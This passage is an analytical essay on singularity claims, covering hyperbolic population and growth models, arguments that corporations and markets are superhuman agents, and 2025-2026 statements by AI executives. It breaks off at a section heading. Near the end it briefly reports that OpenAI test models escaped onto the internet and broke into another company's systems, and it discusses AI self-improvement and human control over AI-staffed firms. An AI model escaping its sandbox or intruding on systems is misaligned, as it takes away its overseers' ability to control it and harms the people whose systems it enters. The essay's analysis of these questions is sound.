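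The first assumption is that technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The second assumption, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that whenever incomes rise above a certain level, population grows until they fall back to it. Better technology therefore increases the population rather than income per person.

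Together, these make a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas bring more food, and the food supports more people. Let technology grow at the rate gN, where g is each person's inventiveness. Because land is limited, population in Kremer's model grows at technology's growth rate divided by land's share of output. Kremer estimates that share at about a third at most, so population grows at least about three times as fast as technology. Population's growth rate is therefore again proportional to N, which makes its path a hyperbola.

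He also tested the idea without fitting a curve to world totals. Among societies that had no contact through which technology could spread, those that began with more people later had faster growth in technology and population. This pattern need not hold among countries in contact, because they can use each other's inventions. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire and was far richer, but it was using inventions from all over the world.

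The simple model can't explain the slowdown after 1960, so Kremer relaxed the second assumption and let population take time to catch up with technology. If technology improves fast enough, incomes gradually rise in the meantime, and at high incomes people have fewer children. The feedback loop that accelerates population growth therefore eventually slows it, even though technology keeps improving.

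### Was the singularity cancelled?

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Paul Christiano, used this history to argue that the technological singularity had been "cancelled". He plotted how long the world economy took to double at each date. The doubling times fell for thousands of years, roughly along a line that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped falling around 1960.

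Alexander's explanation was that population growth stopped keeping up with output growth. Richer couples chose to have fewer children than they could afford, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate. Machines made up for some of the missing workers but not for the missing ideas, because "tractors can't invent things". On this reading, total output stayed on its curve through the Industrial Revolution, but the gains began to go into higher incomes instead of larger populations.

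One of Alexander's readers objected that the graph's horizontal axis showed years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent decades. Moving the reference date to 2050 or 2100 made the last points lie much closer to the line. Alexander replied with a graph by Christiano that showed the same pattern with the size of the economy on that axis instead of the date. This answers the objection, and DeLong's estimates of world output also show the slowdown without any graph.

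The slowdown is better established than its cause. Birth rates in several rich countries had been falling since the nineteenth century, while world population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s. Much of that last acceleration came from medicine and sanitation, which cut death rates in places where birth rates were still high. This only loosely matches the feedback loop Kremer described, in which a larger population invents more and so grows further. Some of the growth just before the 1960s may have been a one-off gain that happened to fit the curve toward a singularity.

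Alexander thought AI could restart the feedback loop. If money can buy AI systems that do research, more output means more researchers, regardless of how many children people have. The AI would not need to be much smarter than a person. The researcher Tom Davidson reaches a similar view in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the models he finds most plausible, ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers has to grow exponentially just to keep the economy growing at a steady rate. Growth speeds up only if extra output also adds to the number of researchers. These models fit both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

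### A smooth curve or a few jumps

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted an equation to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC onwards. In his equation the growth rate is s × Y^B, where Y is output, s is a constant and B is how strongly output feeds back into its own growth rate. Output grows exponentially if B is 0 and follows von Foerster's curve if B is 1.

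Any B above 0 leads to infinity on a finite date, because each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. With Roodman's estimate of about 0.55 for B, each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take a little over three times as long as the first.

Roodman's model also includes chance, so it gives a range of possible growth rates at each level of output. Most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of that range, whereas in a well-calibrated model only a fifth would. Either the model allows for too much chance, or the ancient figures, which scholars pieced together from very little evidence, are smoother than the real history. Projected forward, the model makes an explosion of output all but inevitable, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman did not treat this as a plain forecast, and thought the future could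 also bring implosion, for example if growth crossed environmental limits.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubted that the ancient data could support any such curve. He argued mainly that the data cannot distinguish smooth hyperbolic growth from a few separate jumps with fairly steady growth in between. Kremer's own figures make this hard to dismiss. World population was about 100 million in 500 BC and was growing by 0.14 per cent a year. In every interval he lists from 200 BC to AD 1000, it grew more slowly than that, although it was between one and a half and two and a half times as large. If growth had been hyperbolic, the growth rate would have risen in step with population throughout.

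Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. He is right about the mathematics, since a weaker feedback still leads to infinity. But fitting a smooth curve to three flat stretches separated by two jumps would also give an exponent above 0, so the reply doesn't refute Garfinkel's main point. Cold Takes calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair. Hanson's case for an industrial break is therefore still viable but unproven. The evidence for the slowdown after 1960 is much stronger, because by then governments were counting people and output directly.

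### What people wrote when the date arrived

In an October 2026 retrospective on the paper in *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall called the equation's failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances" (quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). That description fits the mid-twentieth century well, when death rates were falling and birth rates were high, but it fits the earlier part of the curve less well. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon, using only the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the same doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

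The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date "was a joke". He added, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper gave the singularity's date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That range extends to 2032, but the birth rate is too low for a singularity by then. According to Hart, there are now 16 births a year for every thousand people, so population could not grow by more than 1.6 per cent a year even if nobody died.

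Cohen's other criticism was that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing that people have fewer children. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. By the paper's calculation, this control would have to halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. Since then, births per thousand people have fallen from 32 to 16, and the average number of children per woman from five to 2.2. No central control caused this worldwide, although some governments pushed hard to lower birth rates.

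Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, complained that Birchenall had missed the irony. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, says it was meant to show the futility of modelling people as if their behaviour never changed, and to urge them to act before the planet's limits forced change on them. The text mostly supports his reading. The subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and von Foerster and his colleagues extended their curve backwards for fun, which put the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. But they also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and many readers in 1960 took the prediction seriously. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction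 of the human race".

### The same method applied to AI

Cam Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, tried a similar fit on AI, also partly as a joke. He took five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot assistant
- the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI systems without anyone having designed them

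For each measure, Pedersen tried a range of possible singularity dates and recorded how well a hyperbola ending on each date matched the data. If a series curves towards infinity, the match is best at one date and gets worse on either side. If the series is closer to a straight line, the match keeps improving as the date moves further away, because a hyperbola with a very distant end date looks almost straight. Only the count of papers had a best date, a Tuesday in 2034. When a reader found errors in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed exactly the same because the scores had not contributed to it.

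Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. His fits do not support the claim about machines. An exam score cannot pass 100 per cent, so it could never have shown a hyperbola. He had also taken logarithms of the amount of text per dollar, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. The Copilot series had only two data points, which a curve with two adjustable numbers will always match exactly.

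His procedure is still more careful than most, because it allows for a series that gives no date. But someone who tests enough series will eventually find one that peaks, and a few years of data on papers that use a fashionable word are much weaker evidence than two thousand years of population data.

### What an infinite value means

A model that predicts an infinite value must fail by the predicted date, but it can fail long before then. Sandberg took the infinite value as a sign that the model will stop applying near that date. By 2010, von Foerster's formula required population to grow by almost 6 per cent a year. This would have taken roughly the highest birth rates ever recorded in any country, in every country at once, with no deaths. The actual growth rate had started to fall about forty years earlier.

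The curve can't show how the pattern will fail. Pedersen writes that the system either breaks through into something new or levels off, and a curve fitted beforehand looks the same in both cases. It is more informative to examine each link in the loop separately. In 1960 world population was still accelerating, but family sizes in the richest countries already showed that more income did not have to mean more children. For AI, the corresponding questions are whether money keeps buying more research and whether that research keeps raising output.

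Before 1960, world population grew in the pattern of an approaching singularity, at least in the better-documented centuries. Growth then changed from accelerating to slowing, and the singularity did not arrive. Only the few writers who use "singularity" to mean the end of an acceleration can count this change as one that has already happened.

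## Are markets, states and corporations superhuman intelligences?

World population and output could accelerate for centuries and then slow down without any mind above the human level. An intelligence explosion, however, requires systems that outthink people and improve themselves, and human primacy ends only when something other than people makes the final decisions. No machine met either condition before this century. Several writers think that organisations did, and that companies, governments and markets have been superhuman agents for generations.

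### Putting organisations in the place of machines

In 2012 the information scientist Sebastian Benthall took a common argument for worrying about AI and substituted organisations for machines. By an organisation he meant a group of people who coordinate their work, together with the computers they use. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations pursue goals. Economists routinely model them as having preferences, and they are good at getting what they prefer.
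2. Organisations exceed individual people at the skills their goals require.
3. Organisations invest in their own thinking. They hire analysts, buy computers and pay for AI research.
4. So the world already contains superhuman intelligences that strengthen themselves, and some of them may have aims that are bad for people.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, rejected the second premise. He used "superhuman" for an agent at least as good as people at almost everything, including proving theorems, composing music and persuading others. An organisation might be better than people at digging oil wells, but not at every one of these tasks. Benthall answered that an oil company has no reason to compose music, so its intelligence can't be judged by its failure to do so.

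That answer sets too low a standard. A pocket calculator has every skill its purpose requires, but nobody thinks it is a superhuman mind. Muehlhauser also argued, more damagingly, that intelligence should mean *efficient* success across many fields. A firm with 100,000 employees achieves far more than one engineer, but it uses 100,000 brains to do so. Benthall's best reply was that an organisation's computers count as part of it, so the size of a human skull does not limit its thinking. But in 2012 those computers mostly stored and searched data and did calculations, while people still made the plans.

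### Agents that are stronger but no smarter

In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political theorist Runciman (2023) claims less about intelligence and more about power. He describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people began building in the seventeenth century to do what individuals could not. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) called the state an "Artificiall Man" and compared it to a watch. Hobbes wanted a mechanism that would keep working even under a foolish ruler.

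Runciman thinks modern states and companies differ from ancient Rome because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet much the same kind of state and company has made both rich. He thinks the spread of such copies helped bring about the growth, longer lives and large cities of the past two centuries, a transformation he calls "the First Singularity".

Runciman thinks the state has "superagency", the ability to make things happen on a scale no person can match, but is "no smarter than the rest of us". Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than their members. The singularity Runciman describes is therefore not an intelligence explosion, though it might still have ended human primacy.

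Whether the rise of markets, states and corporations was a singularity depends on whether people can overrule them. The East India Company once governed much of India with an army larger than Britain's own. Parliament took its territories away in 1858, and the company ceased to exist in 1874. East Germany is a clearer example, since a sceptic could say that the company was overruled by another artificial agent, the British state. In 1989 and 1990 the people of East Germany brought down their government by protest and then voted their state out of existence. No individual could have done either alone, but human primacy does not require that, just as it does not require one person to be able to dam a river.

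### Old, slow AI

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross gave the comparison its best-known form in a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are legally persons, have goals, and replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells.

Stross compared corporations to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that would turn everything on Earth into them, including people. A car company and a brewery have different official purposes, but both must bring in money or go out of business, so both end up pursuing revenue. Some corporations find it cheaper to change the rules than to compete, so they hire lobbyists. Stross thought that corporations had captured democratic institutions this way, and he saw the political upsets of 2016 as a revolt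 against it.

One of his own figures counts against calling such firms "overlords". A typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted about 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by the time he spoke. If firms are superhuman, they are bad at surviving. A defender can reply that the system of competing firms survives even though individual firms don't, but that makes the market the candidate for a superhuman intelligence rather than the corporation.

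The computer scientist Danny Hillis thinks runaway growth may already be happening. In *Emergences*, a 2019 discussion, he described corporations and nation states as hybrids of people and technology with goals that none of their founders, owners or employees chose. Large firms gather resources, spend some of them on better technology, and use it to gather more. They also remove human discretion. A clerk could once ignore a company policy that made no sense, but often can't when software enforces it.

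Hillis argues that individuals cannot control such systems because of Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. In his version, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, and no person has as many as Google. That requirement is too strict, since a driver can decide where a car goes without controlling most of what happens inside the engine. A controller needs only enough different responses to keep the results that matter within bounds, and a court can break up a company without understanding everything inside it. Hillis does allow that people have some influence.

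The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that as these organisations spread, people on average achieved more of their own goals, including better health and fewer accidents. Hillis answered that this depended on a balance of power, which technology was now tipping towards the largest corporations. Both may be right, since Gopnik was describing the past two centuries and Hillis a recent change.

### Monsters without minds

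Some of the writers who take the comparison furthest deny that institutions think. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, the statistician who placed the singularity in the nineteenth century, argued that markets and bureaucracies are much older relatives of language models. They took up an internet joke that portrays language models as shoggoths, the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebelled against their makers.

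These systems all take in more knowledge than any person could hold and reduce it to something simple enough to act on, such as a price, an official category or an opinion poll. A language model does the same with an enormous body of text. Farrell (2023) adds in *Shoggoths amongst us* that neither the institutions nor the models are "actually intelligent", and that people who see a mind in the market make the same mistake as people who see one in a chatbot. Unlike the models, the institutions "actually run on human beings", as Shalizi (2023) writes in *On Shoggothim*.

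DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls the same institutions "slow-AI" systems but denies that they are artificial intelligences in the usual sense. For DeLong, Farrell and Shalizi, the singularity was a change in how societies handle information. This version is well supported, but it does not meet Vinge's condition because it involves no intellect above the human level.

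At the opposite extreme, the British philosopher Nick Land holds that "capitalism is AI". D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* traces this view to a 1993 essay in which Land described capitalism's history as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". On this view, the intelligence belongs to capital itself, which uses firms, states and people as materials. Epoch Magazine explains that Land also reverses cause and effect, so that the machine intelligence at the end of the process causes the history that leads to it.

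In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes a real pattern when he writes that capital "revolutionizes itself" more thoroughly than any revolution from outside could. Competition explains this pattern without assuming that capital has a mind. Firms that reinvest their profits in better methods grow, the rest shrink, and after a century most production uses methods that nobody planned as a whole. Evolution produced eyes in a similar way. Including a cause that lies in the future would add nothing that anyone could check. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's idea of capital, finds that he identifies important tendencies in capitalism but contradicts himself, which gives reason to doubt that capital has become independent of human beings.

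### Criteria for a superhuman mind

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI theory, makes the most careful case against all these views. It lists the abilities that would make an AI dangerous and checks which of them corporations have.

Corporations' clearest ability is dividing work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on wings, engines and wiring at the same time. Other tasks can't be divided. An example on Arbital is a company of Microsoft's size playing the board game Go in 2010, when programs were still weaker than the best professionals. The company could hire the strongest player available, but ten thousand more employees would hardly improve the moves, so it would probably have lost to the world champion.

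In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. He found the game extremely hard but won after 62 moves. Working together made the team play far better than its average member would have, but not better than the best individual player.

Adding people to a group improves its best idea by less and less. Suppose the quality of each person's idea is normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If people think independently, the best of ten ideas will average about 131, the best of a hundred 150, and the best of a thousand 165. Going from one person to ten adds 9 people and gains 31 points, while going from a hundred to a thousand adds 900 people and gains only 15. Real organisations do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and someone has to recognise the best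 idea. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol in which it made a move that expert commentators took for a mistake and a committee of experts would probably have rejected.

AlphaGo also complicates Arbital's example. Google owned DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, so a corporation had reached superhuman play within six years of the imagined match. Benthall could count this as an organisation improving its own mind, but the improvement came from a machine whose moves the staff could not have found themselves, so it is evidence about AI more than about corporations.

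Arbital finds that corporations fall short on the other criteria:

- **Speed.** A thousand people can do more work in an hour than one person, but they cannot complete a single chain of thought a thousand times faster. A corporation can react no more quickly than its people, and usually reacts more slowly.
- **Efficiency of beliefs.** An agent's beliefs are efficient, relative to yours, if you cannot find a predictable error in them. Corporate forecasts rarely pass. Few firms even use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, perhaps because the results embarrass managers.
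- **Efficiency of strategy.** Here the test is whether you can think of a better way to reach the agent's goals than the one it has chosen. Outsiders can often do this to a corporation, and so can its employees.
- **Rewriting its own basic algorithms.** A firm can reorganise its departments, but most of its thinking happens in human brains, which it cannot redesign.

The last item matters most for an intelligence explosion, but Arbital somewhat understates what organisations have achieved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in Hillis's discussion that the East India Company came to rely on schools that taught uniform handwriting and arithmetic, which made its clerks interchangeable. Filing systems, the telegraph and the computer later changed how organisations store information and make decisions.

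But people devised these improvements, often decades apart, and the improvements did not speed each other up enough to start an explosion. Charles Jones has documented that American incomes grew steadily over 150 years, as one would expect without an explosion. Size does not help either. In data on more than 23,000 listed companies, the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees rises. In Chalmers's terms, the proportionality thesis fails for firms.

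The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, applies them to corporations. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster. Corporations do not fit this description, since no company will ever write an operating system in a minute. A quality superintelligence has thoughts that people cannot reach. Combining many people may not produce such thoughts, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to find general relativity before Einstein. Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together.

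Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes today's markets, states and corporations, because it requires a system to far outperform every group that exists today. That standard changes with the date, so it is hard to apply to the past. Bostrom acknowledges this, noting that the human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and that humanity could on that basis count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of that time. A historian who uses an ancient baseline can therefore find a past rise to something like collective superintelligence. The rise would have been gradual, and humans would have done all the thinking.

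### A test case: the price of lithium

Farrell uses the market for car batteries to explain the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that prices carry knowledge. A battery maker needs to know only what lithium costs, not how it's mined. If a large mine floods, the price rises. Battery makers then use less lithium or try other chemistries, and investors reopen previously unprofitable mines, even though most of these people never hear about the flood.

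The real market did this on a large scale. The price of lithium carbonate in China rose more than tenfold between early 2021 and late 2022, as electric car sales grew rapidly. Mining companies expanded on several continents, and battery makers worked on sodium as a substitute. Supply then exceeded demand, and within about a year the price had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

| Arbital's test | The lithium market | A large mining company |
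|---|---|---|
| Work that many minds can share | Far beyond any person | Far beyond any person |
| One long chain of reasoning | None | As good as its best people |
| Speed | Seconds for a price, years for a mine | No faster than its staff |
| Efficient beliefs | Hard to beat over short periods | Often visibly wrong |
| Efficient strategy | No strategy at all | Often open to improvement |
| Rewriting its basic algorithms | People change the trading rules | Limited to procedures and equipment |

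There is a case for calling markets superhuman, because their prices draw on knowledge that no ministry could easily have collected in full. A market's estimates are also more accurate than a company's. Arbital notes this contrast between a corporation and its shares, whose price often drops after management does something foolish.

A market is not an agent, because it has no aim. If you block a chess program's attack, it searches for another way to win. If a government taxes lithium, the price changes and people buy less, but the market doesn't try to get round the tax. Mining companies may well try, by lobbying or moving, but that plan is theirs and not the market's. Booms and slumps also look more like many people reacting to the same signal than like a decision by one mind. A market is superhuman at summarising information but has no aims, while a company is an agent with more than human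 strength but only roughly human intelligence.

### What follows for AI

People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from the same comparison. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used it against those who fear machines. His *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described technology companies, which already pursued growth at any cost. Salon (2017) quotes his claim that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

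In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agreed that corporations and future AIs are both non-human optimisers. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people value friendships away from a screen, but the company has little incentive to act on this. Alexander denied, however, that this similarity makes fears of AI absurd. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he wrote, but that is no reason to think nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. He also pointed out that philosophers and researchers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised the worry before any technology billionaire took it up.

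Several of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it gives up the argument about AI. Chiang also argued more directly that superintelligence is so vague an idea that one could equally imagine a kindly genie or a machine that only proves theorems. One reader replied that if a superintelligence could take any form, there is little reason to expect a safe one. Chiang's later doubts are more substantial. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports on an essay in which he questions the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion.

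Even if corporations are misaligned superintelligences, the fact that they have not destroyed us does not show that AI won't. Arbital calls arguing otherwise the "precedented therefore harmless" fallacy. The argument works only if whatever kept corporations in check would also restrain an AI, and most of those checks depend on corporations being made of people. Employees of a tobacco company may help to sell something deadly, but they would refuse to let the firm kill them for raw materials. A director who had a rival murdered would go to prison, while the shareholders would get most of the gain. Governments and competitors work at the same speed as the firm and are often more powerful. These checks would not restrain an AI that thought faster than everyone else, copied itself and needed no staff.

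The record of states and corporations is also less reassuring than people who make this argument assume. Runciman lists world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage among the things they have already done, and states still hold enough nuclear weapons to kill much of humanity. It is also a mistake to dismiss the danger of AI because corporations are "the real danger". Both could be dangerous, so anyone who says this has to show separately that AI is harmless or unlikely.

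The comparison is more useful as a source of lessons about control. Stross names two ways regulation fails. Regulators of a complicated industry often come from that industry and return its favours, and rules often arrive too late. When the European rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies took effect in 2011, companies already had other ways to track people. Regulation did make cars safer, but slowly, and seat belts were still not standard in the 1950s. If societies needed decades to restrain organisations that move at human speed, they should not count on improvising rules for something faster. Hillis recommends starting with the corporations we have, because anyone who learned to build safeguards into them could use the knowledge at once.

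### When the staff are software

Every check that depends on people weakens as a firm replaces its staff with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Such a firm could think faster than its competitors, copy its best worker within hours and improve the software it thinks with. Benthall's third premise would then be literally true, and his argument would be much stronger than it was in 2012.

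An early trial of an AI running a business did not suggest that a takeover had begun. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the AI model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and lost money. By the end of the year, with newer models and better tools, the shop had mostly stopped losing money. A second AI acting as chief executive contributed little to this improvement. Procedures and checklists, which human bureaucracies also use, helped much more.

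One shop can't show what more capable agents could do with a large company, and the 2025 models are already out of date. But it does show that AI can take over the work of a manager, which neither a market price nor a filing system could do. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) rejects this reading. It maintains that AI systems, like the older institutions, have nothing one could reasonably call intentions, and that it is a category error to see language models as agents in the making. But Arbital's criteria concern performance. A program that sets prices, detects losses and changes its plan is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters for control, whether or not it has intentions in any deeper sense.

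The same paper suggests that claims about human-level AI influenced the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies, so replacing human officials is already a political question. Farrell had earlier pointed to a practical problem with replacing them. People can usually work out from the paper trail why an official made a decision, but nobody can yet reliably work out why a language model made one.

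People still hold the legal power to stop such firms. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. This protects human control only if the directors understand what they approve and can still run the business after switching off the agents. A company may be unable to do that if it has dismissed the employees who knew how to do the work.

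## Did AI start a singularity in 2025 or 2026?

Several people who build AI agents say a singularity has already begun. Unlike Shalizi and Runciman, they mean one driven by machines, so their claim has to meet the tests Good and Vinge had in mind: ability beyond the human level, machines that improve machines, and a future that informed people can no longer foresee.

### Who says so

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He considered the most significant evidence to be that people could use AI to speed up AI research. He admitted that this differed from a system rewriting its own code without help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described two slower loops, one in which profits from AI pay for more data centres and another in which robots eventually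 build more robots.

Altman expected no dramatic moment. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", and that people who are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

A year later, Altman was blunter, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had just written "We are in the Singularity" on X. Both statements came within days of OpenAI's disclosure that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into another company's systems.

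Musk was replying to a list of recent AI advances, which the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reproduces in *奥特曼马斯克豪言* ("Altman and Musk's bold words"). Three of the five items were mathematical results, two concerned hacking or software flaws, and none was a case of AI improving itself. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, reported Altman's remark as a claim that the technology can now improve itself, but does not quote him mentioning self-improvement.

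Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more careful case in an October lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told them that "the singularity is here" and quoted Vinge's prediction that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. In *Import AI 477*, a newsletter that prints the lecture, Clark (2026) adds that we are in its "early stages". His evidence was that AI had begun to do frontier work in mathematics and biology and to run laboratory equipment. The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross also holds that the singularity has begun.

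Musk made the strongest claim. On 22 November he wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a forum post by srmanuel (2026), *Welcome to the Singularity*. He also welcomed readers to the singularity over a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software, which suggests he uses the word loosely.

Two weeks later, Altman told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In 18 months he had described the present as past the event horizon, inside the singularity, and just before it. He also called "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) a button that nobody had yet pushed. Altman, Musk and Clark have all seen AI development from the inside, but they also have a commercial interest in people's beliefs about how powerful AI is.

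### A singularity without a tipping point

*The Atlantic* criticised Altman for changing the definition of a singularity from a break to a gradual process with no tipping point.

Altman can be partly defended, because a singularity could feel ordinary to the people living through it. Similarly, according to general relativity, someone who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special when crossing the event horizon, although there is no way back. The Industrial Revolution had no single tipping point either, as Hanson's two very different dates for it show.

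However, this defence fails on Altman's own description. He writes that the curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is true at every point of an exponential. A smooth exponential curve therefore has no special date, as Felten's bank account illustrates. If progress has only followed such a curve, 2025 was no more the start of a singularity than 1985 was. Anyone who says that something began in 2025 has to identify a change in the curve or in what drives it.

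An event horizon is also a point of no return, so limits on AI would be useless if humanity had passed it in 2025. But in December Altman said that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people and how fast it may improve itself. He was therefore assuming that people could still control the process, which makes his essay easier to defend as a claim that the process is under way than as a claim that nobody can stop it.

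### The replies

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman on 31 July in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take Vinge's definition to require that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. They argue that today's systems do neither.

On self-improvement, Riemer and Peter point out that a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, stay fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing lasting from the work it does. Making it smarter takes another training run, with new data selected by people, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models help by generating training data and writing code, but say that people start each of these loops.

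The fixed weights matter less than they may seem to, because Good's ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine and need not alter itself. A model with frozen weights would meet his definition if it designed its successor without help, and that successor could then design the next. People's role in each training run is the more serious objection, since an intelligence explosion requires machines to supply the improvements instead of people.

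Riemer and Peter also deny that machines can "surpass" people in general, because intelligence has no single scale on which to compare them. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do. This is a good objection to Musk's "unequivocal" superintelligence but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion, because Chalmers's argument works with any ability that helps to create more of itself. An AI that was better than people only at AI research could still start an explosion.

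Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping human control would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models in July were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's criteria describe the end of human primacy, and later events have not weakened his answer. But his answer does not rule out an intelligence explosion, which could begin with obedient systems assigned to build better ones.

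Some people who define the singularity the same way still disagree about 2026. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, consulted two South African experts who agreed on the test but reached different conclusions.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gave the most detailed reply in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which separates several achievements that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, using a learning method that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that help train the language model it runs on. Klainerman considers all this far from a self-sustaining acceleration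 of general intelligence.

He compares the problem to making life from chemicals. Chemists can produce many of a cell's components, but reactions that work alone may fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has made the components sustain one another. He argues that AI can similarly improve particular parts of AI under human direction without forming a self-sustaining process.

The comparison with a cell shows that having the parts is not enough, but it is limited because a half-finished cell does nothing, while half-automated research can already be faster than research without automation. Good's loop requires complete independence from people, but the acceleration that leads up to it does not.

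Klainerman also doubts that optimisation can produce new concepts. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he asks. AI systems reduce an error or raise a score that people have chosen, and he sees no score that would lead a system to invent calculus. He therefore expects people to keep making the major improvements in AI that need new ideas. How much this matters depends on whether AI needs fundamentally new concepts or only a lot more clever engineering. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about engineering.

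### Superhuman in places

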